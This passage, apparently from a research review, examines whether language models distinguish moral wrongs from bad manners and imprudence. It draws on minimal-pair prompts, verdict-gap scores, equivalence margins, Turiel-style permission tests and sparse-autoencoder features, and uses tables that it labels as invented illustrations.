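A part of the model that responded to any one of the three properties would distinguish the prompt about lying from the one about the capital of France. The prompt about avoiding the host is a much better comparison because it differs from the prompt about lying only in its moral content.

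Liga and colleagues ran into this problem in a pilot study. They began with 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones, which ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had different answer words, such as "warm" and "cool". In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral answers than on the descriptive ones. They then compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms, with both sets ending in "is morally" and using the same answer words. Averaged over all heads, the effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on descriptive pairs, but only 1.03 times the effect on pairs about other norms. Moral content therefore explained hardly any of the original difference. The rest came from the ending of the prompt, the answer words or the fact that the descriptive pairs judged nobody's conduct, and the pilot could not show which.

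### Pairs that differ in as little as possible

For the main study, Liga and colleagues prepared new minimal pairs, each with a better and a worse version. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child at the playground. Other-norm pairs differ by a non-moral standard. In one, someone inspects or forgets the tent before the first camping trip. In one descriptive pair, the harvest follows a season of steady rain or severe drought.

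The other-norm pairs are the most important addition because they require a judgment of conduct but not a moral one. The researchers matched them to the moral pairs as closely as they could. The two versions of a pair have the same number of tokens and differ in one to three of them, and both groups use the same four sentence patterns in similar proportions. The researchers made 5,000 random selections of other-norm pairs and kept the selection closest to the moral pairs in length and in the size and position of the changed words. After five annotators rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, 80 moral, 107 other-norm and 40 descriptive pairs remained.

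The descriptive pairs match the others less well. They are all about things rather than people, so if a model responds differently to them, the reason could be that they contain no conduct to judge or just that they don't mention a person. The researchers later added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing the raffle at a village fair. These pairs include a person but no conduct to judge.

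A model sees each phrase inside a frame, which is the fixed text around it. Both main frames open with two sentences, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre on the highway bad. The phrase follows, with one of two endings:

- **With the cue word:** "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally"
- **Without it:** "Mocking a crying child at the playground is"

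The two opening sentences make a verdict more likely. After a bare "is", a model may well continue with "a" or "not". When the researchers tested prompts without "morally" on Llama-3.2-1B, evaluative words received 2 to 16% of the probability without the opening sentences and 31 to 63% with them. The opening sentences don't mention conduct or any standard for judging it. Since they are the same in both frames, any difference in the model's response must come from the word "morally".

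The researchers ran these prompts on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, far fewer than the systems behind the leading chatbots have. But their developers have published the parameters, so anyone can examine and change the models' inner workings. The instruction-tuned models received plain text rather than a conversation, so the results show how they complete a sentence, which may differ from how they would answer a user.

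### From probabilities to a verdict

To turn the model's next-token probabilities into a verdict, Liga and colleagues chose 14 positive answer words, including "acceptable", "right", "good", "ethical" and "sensible", and 14 negative ones, including "wrong", "bad", "immoral", "inappropriate" and "foolish". They then calculated:

score = total probability of the positive words − total probability of the negative words

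verdict gap = score of the better version − score of the worse version

These invented numbers show how this works:

| Phrase | Positive words | Negative words | Score | Verdict gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | |
| Mocking a crying child | 0.10 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.85 |
| Inspecting the tent | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | |
| Forgetting the tent | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.65 |
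| Harvest after steady rain | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | |
| Harvest after severe drought | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.65 |

For the moral pair, the gap is 0.40 − (−0.45) = 0.85. Subtracting one version's score from the other's removes any general preference for cheerful words. If the model's score were 0.1 higher for both the comforting and the mocking, the gap would still be 0.85.

In this example, the moral gap is 0.20 larger than the other two. Suppose these numbers came from the frame with "morally". If removing that word lowered the moral gap to 0.67 and left the others unchanged, the word would account for nearly all of the difference. If the moral gap stayed at 0.85, the word would not explain the difference, but severity still might, because mocking a child may be a more serious failing than forgetting a tent.

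The choice of answer words also affects the size of the gap. The list includes "foolish" for imprudence and "inappropriate" for bad manners, but not "rude" or "ugly". If a model completes the phrase about avoiding the host with "rude", the score misses that negative judgment of the guest. A smaller gap for etiquette than for morality could therefore occur simply because the list suits moral verdicts better.

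The gap also depends on the total probability of the answer words. If all 28 words share 3% of it, the gap cannot exceed 0.06, however clear the model's preference. For prompts like this, the researchers used the logarithm of the positive total minus the logarithm of the negative total, which depends only on the ratio between the two. When studying attention heads, they also left out any pair for which a model's gap was below 0.02, since there would be no preference to explain. Their findings about the heads therefore apply to pairs where the model's preference already matches people's judgment of which version is better.

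### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

Researchers who see the results before choosing which frame to emphasise, which words to count and which parts of the model to examine could easily, without meaning to, pick the combination that makes moral judgment look most or least distinctive. Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, frames, answer words and analyses, the parts of the model they would test and the rules for keeping a pair. They ran the models on all 282 candidate pairs but looked at no results until they had used the annotators' ratings to decide which pairs to keep, so nobody could drop a pair because a model had given an inconvenient answer to it.

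The researchers also chose attention heads using the old pairs and tested them on the new ones. The heads that seem most moral on one set of pairs are partly those that happen to suit that set, so they will usually do a little worse on another.

If a model responds similarly to cruelty and rudeness, that could mean either that it has no distinct moral judgment or that it treats manners as a moral matter. The researchers decided in advance that similar responses in the chosen heads would mean that those heads are used for normative evaluation in general.

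They did the same for tests they added later, and at least once this prevented them from drawing a conclusion. They wanted to know whether the word "logically" would set pairs about evidence apart as "morally" might set moral pairs apart. They agreed to interpret this comparison only if "logically" first made the models' verdicts on the evidence pairs stand out more in at least five of seven models. It did so in none, so they did not interpret the comparison.

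### How small must a difference be?

If a researcher finds no statistically significant difference between moral and other-norm pairs, that means only that the data do not rule out a difference of zero. In a small study, they may not rule out a very large difference either. To conclude that a model treats the two kinds of pairs alike, the researcher needs an equivalence margin (a range of differences considered too small to matter) and evidence that the true difference lies within it.

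Liga and colleagues measured what share of the total effect of all attention heads came from ten heads in each model. Their main comparison was the ratio of this share on moral pairs to the share on other-norm pairs. If the ten heads accounted for 12% of the effect on moral pairs and 10% on other-norm pairs, the ratio would be 1.2. They redrew the pairs at random 10,000 times to calculate a confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. They set the equivalence margin at 0.8 to 1.25.

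The next table uses invented results to show how their rules work.

| Ratio | Confidence interval | Significantly different from 1? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.70 to 2.40 | No | Inconclusive |
| 1.02 | 0.93 to 1.11 | No | No meaningful difference |
| 1.08 | 1.02 to 1.15 | Yes | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| 1.35 | 1.10 to 1.65 | Yes | Weak to moderate moral preference |
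| 1.90 | 1.60 to 2.25 | Yes | Strong moral preference |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but only the second is evidence that the heads treat moral and other norms alike. The first leaves open the possibility that the heads carry more than twice as large a share on moral pairs as on other pairs. The third result is significant, but the heads still treat the two kinds of pair almost equally. If an interval lay entirely below 1 and extended outside the margin, the heads would carry a smaller share on moral pairs.

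The lower limit, 0.8, is 1 divided by the upper limit, 1.25, so the margin stays the same if the researcher divides the other-norm share by the moral share instead. The US Food and Drug Administration uses this familiar range to judge whether two averages are equivalent, but that doesn't show that a difference of a fifth is unimportant inside a language model. In the study by Liga and colleagues, both main intervals for attention heads fell inside 0.8 to 1.25. Someone looking for a slight moral specialisation could reasonably apply a narrower margin to the reported intervals.

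### Asking a model Turiel's questions

These pairs test whether a model responds differently to moral content, but not whether it thinks a moral wrong would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it. Two acts could have the same verdict gap even if the model would consider only one of them wrong once both were allowed. A researcher can turn Turiel's question about authority into a test for models by measuring how much the model's condemnation of an act drops when the act is permitted.

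The researcher could take three mild failings at a school that people rate as equally serious. One pupil teases a classmate about their shoes, another wears pyjamas to class, and a third goes out to play in the cold without a coat. Before asking the model for a verdict on each case, the researcher adds an announcement by the head teacher that pupils are allowed to do what the pupil did. Because any extra sentence may change a model's answer, a comparison version instead includes an announcement of similar length about something irrelevant, such as repainting the hall.

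Condemnation here means the total probability of the negative words minus that of the positive words, which is the earlier score with its sign reversed. The numbers in this table are invented. In the last column, the head teacher's announcement is still irrelevant, but the pupil who does the act has said they accept whatever happens to them as a result.

| Act | Irrelevant announcement | Permission | Drop after permission | Drop when the pupil accepts the consequences |
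|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing a classmate | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Wearing pyjamas to class | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Going out without a coat | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Permission removes three quarters of the condemnation of the pyjamas but only an eighth of the condemnation of the teasing. Permission alone does not distinguish the teasing from the missing coat, because prudential judgments can also survive it. The last column distinguishes them, since most of the objection to the missing coat disappears once the pupil accepts the consequences, while the objection to the teasing survives.

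If a model judged all conduct the same way, the drops should be about the same for all three acts. A pattern like the one in the table would be evidence against this, but, as with people, it would not show that a separate moral process produced the answers. The researcher would also need dozens of acts of each kind, rather than one, and would have to decide in advance how close two average drops must be to count as equal.

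Liga and colleagues' list of answer words includes "permissible" and "forbidden". Once the head teacher has allowed teasing, a model may give "permissible" a high probability just because the word correctly describes the new rule. The researcher should remove both words or ask directly whether the act is wrong. The researcher should also check each act. Taking a classmate's pencil would be a poor moral example, because if the head teacher declares that all pencils are shared, taking one is no longer stealing.

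The announcement should explicitly permit the act. If the head teacher only says that there is no rule against it, as in Turiel's question, the model may assume that the head teacher still disapproves. Nichols's scenario was clearer because the dinner hosts explicitly allowed the spitting.

A sensible test would vary the place as well as the authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1993 study by Larry Nucci and Turiel in which orthodox Jewish children thought no authority could permit certain breaches of religious rules, but did not think those rules applied to everyone. A model that had learned this attitude from religious texts would appear to be making moral judgments if the researcher asked only whether an authority could permit the breach.

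Companies often do not reveal the probabilities behind a chatbot's answers. In that case, the researcher can ask for a rating of wrongness from 0 to 9, repeat each question many times in new conversations, and compare the average drops in rating.

### Why the acts must be equally serious

In the classic vignettes, the moral wrongs are usually worse than the conventional ones, so even a model that doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong could produce Turiel's pattern. Suppose permission always lowers the model's condemnation score by 0.25. The score for hitting a classmate might fall from 0.80 to 0.55, and the score for chewing gum from 0.25 to 0. If the researcher records only whether the model still condemns each act, hitting will look independent of authority and chewing gum will look conventional, even though permission lowered both scores by the same amount.

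Measuring the drop would reveal this, but only if permission subtracts a fixed amount of condemnation. If permission halves condemnation instead, hitting falls by 0.40 and chewing gum by about 0.13, which makes it look as though hitting depends *more* on authority. Comparing percentage drops would solve this problem but fail under subtraction, where hitting loses 31% of its condemnation and chewing gum loses all of it. The researcher doesn't know in advance which rule the model follows. If both acts start at 0.50, either rule reduces both to 0.25, so a model that doesn't distinguish between them will show equal drops.

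Matching acts for seriousness requires ratings from people. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) is a partial precedent, as it tests models on moral vignettes grouped into blocks with similar human ratings. One block includes a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike (3.7), a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats (3.6) and a teenager who chuckles at an amputee (3.4). These vignettes represent different moral principles, so a researcher comparing morality with manners or prudence would have to build similar blocks for those norms.

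Ratings of seriousness can be unreliable. In the study by Liga and colleagues, annotators almost always agreed about which version of a pair was better, scoring 0.977 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When they rated how much worse the other version was, agreement was only 0.335. A researcher therefore needs many raters for each act, and even then people and the model may disagree. If people rate two acts as equally bad but the model starts out at 0.60 for one and 0.40 for the other, the acts are still not matched for the model. Liga and colleagues therefore made two separate comparisons, one between pairs with similar human ratings and another between pairs with similar verdict gaps in the model.

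Serious breaches of convention that involve no moral wrong are also hard to find. Wearing pyjamas to a funeral is much worse than wearing them to class, mainly because it may hurt the grieving family, which makes the objection partly moral. Mild breaches are less likely to have this problem. Teasing someone about their shoes and wearing pyjamas to class may be about equally bad, and the pyjamas are unlikely to hurt anybody. But results from mild acts would show little about how a model judges serious wrongs such as theft or assault. Those results could also depend entirely on how the acts are matched for seriousness, as may have happened in Fitton and Dowker's study of children.

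### Vignettes that the model has already read

Turiel's examples appear in textbooks, articles and websites, often beside the answers people usually give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases of hitting, wearing pyjamas to school and spitting at dinner, and reports what most participants said about each. A model trained on such pages may have learned that teachers can permit pyjamas but not hitting, as it would learn any other fact. Its answers would then match Turiel's pattern whether or not it treated moral and conventional wrongs differently in general.

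Material from published experiments is convenient because people's answers are already available for comparison. In 2023 Nie, Zhang and colleagues collected stories from 24 cognitive science papers to test how language models make causal and moral judgments. Anyone who reuses such stories has to consider whether they, and perhaps the results, were in a model's training data.

Familiar vignettes are likely to make the difference between moral and conventional acts look too large. Suppose permission reduces condemnation by 0.05 for hitting and 0.45 for wearing pyjamas, but by 0.10 and 0.20 for a new pair of acts that people consider equally serious. The difference is 0.40 with the classic acts and only 0.10 with the new ones. Familiarity could plausibly explain much of that gap, so the researcher should rely on the new acts.

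Liga and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using phrases that did not exist when the developers trained the models. The training data surely included descriptions of people comforting crying children, but not this set of labelled pairs. But new wording may not be enough for a test based on Turiel's questions, because a model could still recognise the familiar situation of a teacher lifting a rule.

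One remedy is to change the facts so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In a boxing class, for example, hitting is part of the lesson and both children have agreed to it. A model that condemns this as strongly as hitting in a playground is probably repeating what it has read. Another remedy is to use made-up acts, as Smetana did with "piggling". The researcher could tell the model either that piggling makes other children cry or that it breaks a school rule, and then say that the head teacher allows it. The model cannot have read what people usually say about piggling, so it would have to rely on the description.

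## Do models' answers treat moral wrongs differently from bad manners and imprudence?

### Naming the standard

Liga and colleagues tested whether their 14 models could identify which standard applied to a behavior, since a model that could not tell morality from manners could hardly judge the two by different standards. They gave each model a phrase such as "Avoiding the host when you arrive at a party", followed by "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities it assigned to a few fixed words for each standard. Each prompt began with five example sentences, one for each standard, to show the model which labels were available.

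| Standard | Label words | How often the models ranked this standard first when the annotators had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | morality, ethics | 88% |
| Prudential | prudence, safety | 88% |
| Etiquette | manners, politeness | 84% |
| Aesthetic | taste, beauty | 92% |
| Epistemic | evidence, logic | 81% |

Individual models agreed with the annotators on 81 to 92% of the 318 prompts, where random guessing would give 20%. Even Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest, reached 84%. The models mostly confused etiquette with aesthetics, epistemic matters with moral ones, and moral matters with prudential ones. Some of these mistakes are understandable, since citing a statistic without checking it is an epistemic fault that may also mislead other people.

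Without the five examples, agreement fell to between 54 and 76%, and each of the seven base models did worse than its instruction-tuned version, by 3 to 15 percentage points. With the examples, neither version was consistently ahead. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have made the models more ready to use these labels, while the base models could already make the distinction once they saw what the labels were.

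The percentages only show which of the offered labels a model gave the highest probability. Even with the examples, the label words together received just 8 to 13% of the probability. If not limited to the labels, a model would usually have continued "is a matter of" with another word, such as "time" or "opinion".

A correct label also doesn't show that the model reaches its verdict differently for each kind of norm. It could recognise from the words "host" and "party" that a phrase concerns manners, then judge the guest by the same general standard of good and bad conduct that it applies to theft.

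When the prompt did not contain the word "morally", the median verdict gap across the 14 models was 0.71 for moral pairs and 0.68 for other-norm pairs. So the models preferred the better conduct about as strongly in moral cases, such as comforting a child rather than mocking it, as in matters of manners, prudence, taste and evidence. These results give little sign that models generally judge moral wrongs more harshly, though equally strong verdicts could still come from different processes.

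### An earlier attempt to teach models the labels

Well before this, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) built *Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset of norms for language models. They collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a set of short stories. Crowd workers then wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" about them, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and sorted the rules into four categories.

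| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Morality or ethics | Principles of right and wrong conduct | It's wrong to turn your back on friends who need help |
| Social norms | Appropriate behaviour, especially social conventions | It's good to shake hands with your opponent after losing |
| Advice | Prudent behaviour that improves one's own life | It's good to take the medicine your doctor prescribes |
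| "It is what it is" | How things are, without any norm | It is nice to be tall |

The first three categories correspond closely to moral, conventional and prudential judgments. But Forbes and colleagues separated them for the practical purpose of marking the rules they most wanted to collect, those about morality and social norms. Workers could put a rule in several categories, and the instructions acknowledged that the lines were not always clear. Nobody asked workers whether shaking hands would still be good if the league abolished the custom. The labels therefore show how workers classified a rule, but not whether they would still endorse it under different conditions.

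The workers did separate moral judgment from social pressure. They also rated how good or bad each action was and how much pressure their culture put on people to do or avoid it. They rated some actions as good or bad but up to the individual, and others as morally neutral but subject to strong social pressure.

Forbes and colleagues trained several language models on this collection. Given a new situation, a model had to write a rule of thumb and state its category and other properties. Human raters then checked whether the category fitted the rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 0.75. Rules picked at random from the collection, with the labels that people had given them, scored 0.73. Because that score mostly reflects how far one group of people agreed with another about the categories, the small gap doesn't show that the model learned almost nothing.

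In a second, more informative task, the researchers specified a category and the other properties, and the model had to write a rule to match. GPT-2 XL scored 0.71 for category, compared with 0.59 for random rules. A version trained only on the collection scored 0.67, so most of the improvement over random rules came from the collection. These models could learn to write something that sounded more like advice or more like a moral rule when they were explicitly trained on the labels. The models in the study by Liga and colleagues needed only five examples, which suggests that models already learn much of the distinction from ordinary text.

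### The same harm to someone else or to oneself

The main pairs used by Liga and colleagues differ in topic as well as in standard. If a model judges mocking a crying child more harshly than forgetting a tent, it may be responding to children and tears rather than to a moral wrong. To avoid this problem, the researchers wrote 35 twins, each made of two minimal pairs that share the situation, the verb and the change between the better and the worse version, and differ only in who bears the consequences. In one twin, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in the first pair, which is a moral matter, and without fastening their own in the second, which is a prudential one. Five of the twins instead contrast telling somebody something, a moral matter, with drawing a conclusion, an epistemic one.

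Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, filled in the form that human annotators had used for the main pairs. They kept 23 twins in which both members clearly belonged to the intended standard. The researchers had first compared the models' answers with those of the human annotators on 242 earlier pairs. The models agreed closely with the annotators on clear cases but were more lenient, and would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators had rejected. Human annotators might therefore have rejected a few of the 23 twins.

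When asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the 14 models gave the moral words more probability for the moral phrase than for its counterpart in a median of 80% of the 23 twins. Their hidden states also distinguished the two. This is better evidence than the earlier labelling result, because a change of topic cannot explain it.

The researchers then compared the verdict gaps in two frames, with and without the word "morally", which gave 28 comparisons across 14 models. The gap was clearly larger for the moral member in 11 comparisons and clearly smaller in none. Four of the 11 came from the two largest models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B, which showed the difference in both frames.

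Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the models treated both members alike, fewer than one of the 28 comparisons should favour the moral member this clearly. The comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same twins and some of the models are closely related, but no comparison clearly favoured the other member, which also suggests a real tendency. The remaining 17 comparisons do not show that the models treated the two members equally, because with only 23 twins the study could miss a modest preference in either direction.

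So at least some models respond to who gets hurt, not just to how dangerous the act is. A model that rated only the danger of an unfastened seatbelt would have judged the parent and the solitary driver the same way. This sensitivity fits the moral-content reading, since concern for other people is central to most accounts of morality, including Frankena's.

This pattern of answers fits the general-norm reading almost as well. Someone who thinks all misconduct differs only in degree can still believe it is worse to endanger a child than to endanger oneself. A model with a single scale from good to bad would give the same answers if it placed harm to others closer to the bad end. The twins match the two acts in physical harm but not in seriousness.

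The seatbelt example also changes other things. A child depends on the driver and cannot sensibly agree to the risk, whereas an adult can accept a risk to themselves. A model might be responding to the child's vulnerability or the parent's responsibility. These are plainly moral considerations, but a test that changes them all at once cannot show which one affects the model's answer.

A stricter test would adjust the risks until the model condemned both acts equally. For example, the parent might leave the child unbelted while the car moves slowly across an empty car park, and the solitary driver might go unbelted on a motorway. The researcher could then ask, as with the pupil who goes out without a coat, whether accepting the consequences excuses the solitary driver but not the parent.

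There are no twins for etiquette, and they would be hard to write. Bad manners usually affect other people already, so changing who bears the consequences would not turn a rude act into a cruel one. A researcher would have to change the kind of effect instead, for example from a breach of custom that nobody minds to one that humiliates a guest. The 11 results therefore compare morality mostly with prudence, and do not show whether models judge cruelty differently from rudeness.

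These findings also don't establish what larger systems do. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models from most major providers with a nationally representative survey of people. The models weighted concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty differently from people and from each other, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. To find out how a leading chatbot judges the two drivers, one would have to ask it.

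### Moral content in ratings of grammar and price

If a model keeps different standards apart, how wrong an act is should not affect how the model rates the grammar of a sentence describing it. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 actions that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer medicine. They described each action in four versions, from a correct sentence to one with several mistakes. They then asked people and models to rate the 68 sentences from −10 to +10, sometimes for grammar and sometimes for morality.

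People's grammar ratings were almost unrelated to their moral ratings, with a correlation of only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was much higher in several models whose parameters are public, including Qwen2.5 7B (0.46) and Gemma 3 27B (0.40). Qwen gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a grammatically correct sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water. The models available only through their companies' services did not show this effect.

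Bad conduct lowered the ratings for grammar, but bad grammar had little effect on the moral ratings. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings agreed almost perfectly with people's (0.97) and had practically no relationship with grammaticality (0.05).

Cho and colleagues found a similar effect on judgments of economic value, including in some closed models. They placed an object of known value in the background of each scene, such as a watch on the wrist of a nurse at the kidney donation, and asked the models to rate its economic value. GPT-5.4 nano's ratings correlated at 0.46 with the morality of the scene and 0.60 with the object's actual price. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated more strongly with morality (0.73) than with price (0.24).

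The price result is less convincing because the comparison was with shop prices rather than people's estimates. People, too, might assume that something displayed next to counterfeit medicine was cheap or fake. In the grammar test, people rated the same sentences and did not make the models' mistake.

These findings count against a clean separation of standards, at least in the smaller open models. They also fit poorly with the simplest general-norm reading, in which one overall sense of good and bad should spread in both directions. Moral content seems to have had an unusually strong influence. However, the moral differences in these sentences were enormous, while the grammatical ones were only a handful of errors. If a mild discourtesy lowered the grammar rating much less than a terrible crime did, the cause might be strength of feeling in the text rather than morality. Cho and colleagues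 report that positive or negative tone did not explain the effect on prices, which makes that explanation somewhat less likely. Grammar and price are also further from morality than manners and prudence are, since neither concerns how people should treat each other or look after themselves.

### What GPT-4's explanations can show

Turiel also asked children why an act was wrong. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) put a version of that question to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They used ten transgressions from Aharoni's earlier research, some moral and some conventional. GPT-4 and 68 students in an introductory philosophy course explained why each act was or was not wrong, and the researchers selected the best student answer for each act.

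A sample of 286 American adults read the ten pairs of explanations without being told that a computer had written half of them. Participants said which explanation they agreed with more and which writer seemed more virtuous, intelligent or trustworthy, among other questions. They preferred GPT-4 on almost every question. Once they were told that each pair contained one computer-written explanation, they identified it more often than chance, possibly because it seemed better.

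The study measured what readers thought of the explanations, not whether GPT-4 judged the moral acts differently from the conventional ones. Readers could prefer its answers about both because it wrote more clearly, or because it gave sound reasons that had played no part in its verdict. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the preference to style.

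The explanations themselves could provide evidence. In one case, a man holds a passerby at gunpoint to get money for drugs. GPT-4 objected that he had threatened the victim's life and violated their right to safety and autonomy, which Turiel would have counted as moral reasons. Almost anyone would say the same about an armed robbery, so the conventional cases would be more revealing. A researcher could record whether GPT-4 referred to custom in those cases or again identified a victim. With only ten acts, this would be a small test, and the researcher would still need to ask what happens when the custom changes.

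### Questions about authority, rules and punishment

A non-exhaustive search of the literature in December 2026 found no study that had put Turiel's full set of questions to a language model, including the leading models of that year. A few studies have tested something close to individual questions from the set.

The closest result on authority comes from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). Some of its scenarios included an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger. Changing the circumstances in these scenarios greatly altered people's judgments but barely affected the models'. According to the study, this is because training models to follow instructions leads them to treat the command as binding, even when the stakes are high.

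If that is right, the models did the opposite of what Turiel's moral pattern requires, because they let an authority's order settle a question about serious harm. But a verdict may barely change for some other reason. Researchers would need to compare the same scenario with and without the order to isolate its effect. An order to stand down also differs from permission to do harm. A soldier who disobeys may endanger others or face punishment, whereas a pupil whose teacher permits hitting can choose not to hit anyone. A model might therefore defer to the order and still answer that the teacher's permission does not make hitting acceptable.

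Harmless taboo acts, like those in Haidt's stories, would suit the missing test. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* presented such acts, which people strongly condemn, to GPT-4o, o1-Preview and GPT-5. If a model's answer was that an act harmed nobody but would be wrong even where everyone allowed it, the answer would follow the moral pattern without the harm that Turiel thought necessary. If the objection disappeared where everyone allowed the act, the answers would treat the taboo as a local custom.

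*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) asked models when people may break a rule. In one example, a camp bans cannonballing into the pool so that the splashing won't ruin some art, and the model has to decide whether a particular camper may do it anyway. A good answer depends on the rule's purpose, since there is little reason to enforce the ban when no art is nearby.

Turiel kept the act the same and removed the rule, whereas this test keeps the rule and changes the circumstances. A model's answers could fully reflect the purpose of the pool rule and still treat hitting as acceptable once a school drops its rule against it. The example could easily be extended, though. After asking about exceptions, the researcher could say that the camp has withdrawn the ban, then compare the model's answer with its answer about a withdrawn ban on pushing other children into the pool.

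In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied punishment by asking what observers would do, and should do, after somebody breaks a norm. They used 450 scenarios from the Social Chemistry collection to compare the answers of 871 people with those of six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Possible responses included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person, telling an authority and staying away. People's answers depended heavily on how close the observer was to the person who broke the norm.

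| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the person verbally or physically |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

The models predicted more sanctions than people did, choosing gossip and verbal confrontation too often. The closed models, however, chose doing nothing more often when the observer was a stranger. When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models chose gossip less often and confrontation more often, while people still favoured restraint.

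The study by Rai and colleagues does not establish whether models expect different sanctions for moral wrongs and bad manners. It selected about 90 scenarios for each of five moral concerns, such as care and fairness, but some of the rules behind them were judgments like "it is rude to". It also mainly compares observers rather than kinds of norm. Expected sanctions increased with how inappropriate or how wrong an act seemed, more steeply in several models than in people. The pattern was broadly the same for both ratings, which gives no sign that the models reserve punishment for moral wrongs. But similar patterns are to be expected, because many acts are both inappropriate and wrong.

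A researcher could make a better comparison with the same data by separating out the acts that people found socially inappropriate but not morally wrong. People rated 78% of the scenarios as socially inappropriate and 73% as morally wrong. If models predicted confrontation for moral wrongs but only gossip for equally serious breaches of manners, their answers would distinguish the two. Punishment would still be a weaker test than permission, because people also punish breaches of convention, and a model that predicts too much punishment in all cases would make the difference harder to see.

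## Could the wording of the prompt create the difference?

The models in the study by Liga and colleagues judged moral pairs and pairs about other norms about equally strongly when the prompt did not include the word "morally". Adding the word changed this considerably. The table gives the median verdict gap across the 14 models.

| Kind of pair | Without "morally" | With "morally" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
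| Moral | 0.71 | 1.00 | +0.29 |
| Other-norm | 0.68 | 0.69 | +0.01 |
| Descriptive | 0.64 | 0.37 | −0.27 |

The word "morally" in the prompt accounts for about nine tenths of the difference between moral and other-norm pairs. With the word, the gap for moral pairs is larger by 0.31, or 45%, but without it the gap is larger by only 0.03. A researcher who had used only prompts with "morally" could easily have been misled into concluding that models judge cruelty more strongly than rudeness or imprudence. The researcher would also have found a gap for cruelty and theft nearly three times the gap for descriptive pairs, such as good and bad harvests, although the two are almost the same without the word.

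Part of the moral lead comes from how often the models used the listed answer words. Adding "morally" raised the total probability of those words from 59% to 75% for moral pairs, hardly changed it for other-norm pairs (56% to 58%) and lowered it for descriptive pairs (48% to 43%). Dividing each gap by this probability reduces the moral lead with the cue word from 45% to about 12%. This correction is rough because it divides one median by another, but it suggests that adding "morally" mainly makes a model more likely to give some verdict from the list about an act such as mocking a crying child, and only slightly increases its preference for negative verdicts over positive ones.

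Content still matters, because the models responded very differently to the same word depending on the phrase before it. One simple explanation is that people often write "morally wrong" about cruelty and seldom about camping equipment. A model could learn this pattern and still judge cruelty and camping equipment by one general standard.

### Features that respond to the word

The cue word also complicated the search for moral features. Liga and colleagues examined 14 SAEs covering seven of their models, some at several layers. Using their older pairs, they kept a feature if switching from one version of a pair to the other changed its activity more for moral pairs than for neutral ones, such as a pair about the weather in Paris in summer and winter. They found between 37 and 222 such features in each SAE, but far fewer when they compared the moral pairs with other-norm pairs instead. If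 not for the cue word, this drop would suggest that most of the features respond to judgments of conduct in general, which moral and other-norm pairs share and neutral pairs lack.

But the moral and other-norm prompts also shared the ending "is morally", while the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". To find out which mattered, the researchers swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activity of 91 of these features.

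| Prompt | Ending | Average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | Its usual ending | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

How strongly the features activated depended mostly on how the prompt ended. A neutral prompt that ended in "morally" activated them nearly two thirds as much as a moral prompt did, while a moral prompt that ended in "typically" barely activated them.

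The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 SAEs. When the prompt ended in "morally", descriptive phrases activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Without the word, moral phrases activated them only 1 to 33% as strongly as they did with it. A prompt about the harvest that ends in "morally" therefore activates these features much more than a prompt about mocking a child that lacks the word. The features distinguish moral from neutral prompts mostly by detecting the word "morally", so that distinction isn't enough reason to call them moral features.

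Removing the features changed the models' verdicts on every kind of pair. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the cue word present, the verdict gap fell by 0.27 for moral pairs, 0.19 for other-norm pairs and 0.10 for descriptive pairs, beyond the effect of removing random features. With several other SAEs, the gap grew.

These results don't rule out moral information elsewhere in the hidden state, because the SAEs miss most of what changes between the two versions of a pair. With the cue word present, 13 of the 14 SAEs reconstructed that change less accurately, on average, than if they had assumed no change.

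### Other words in its place

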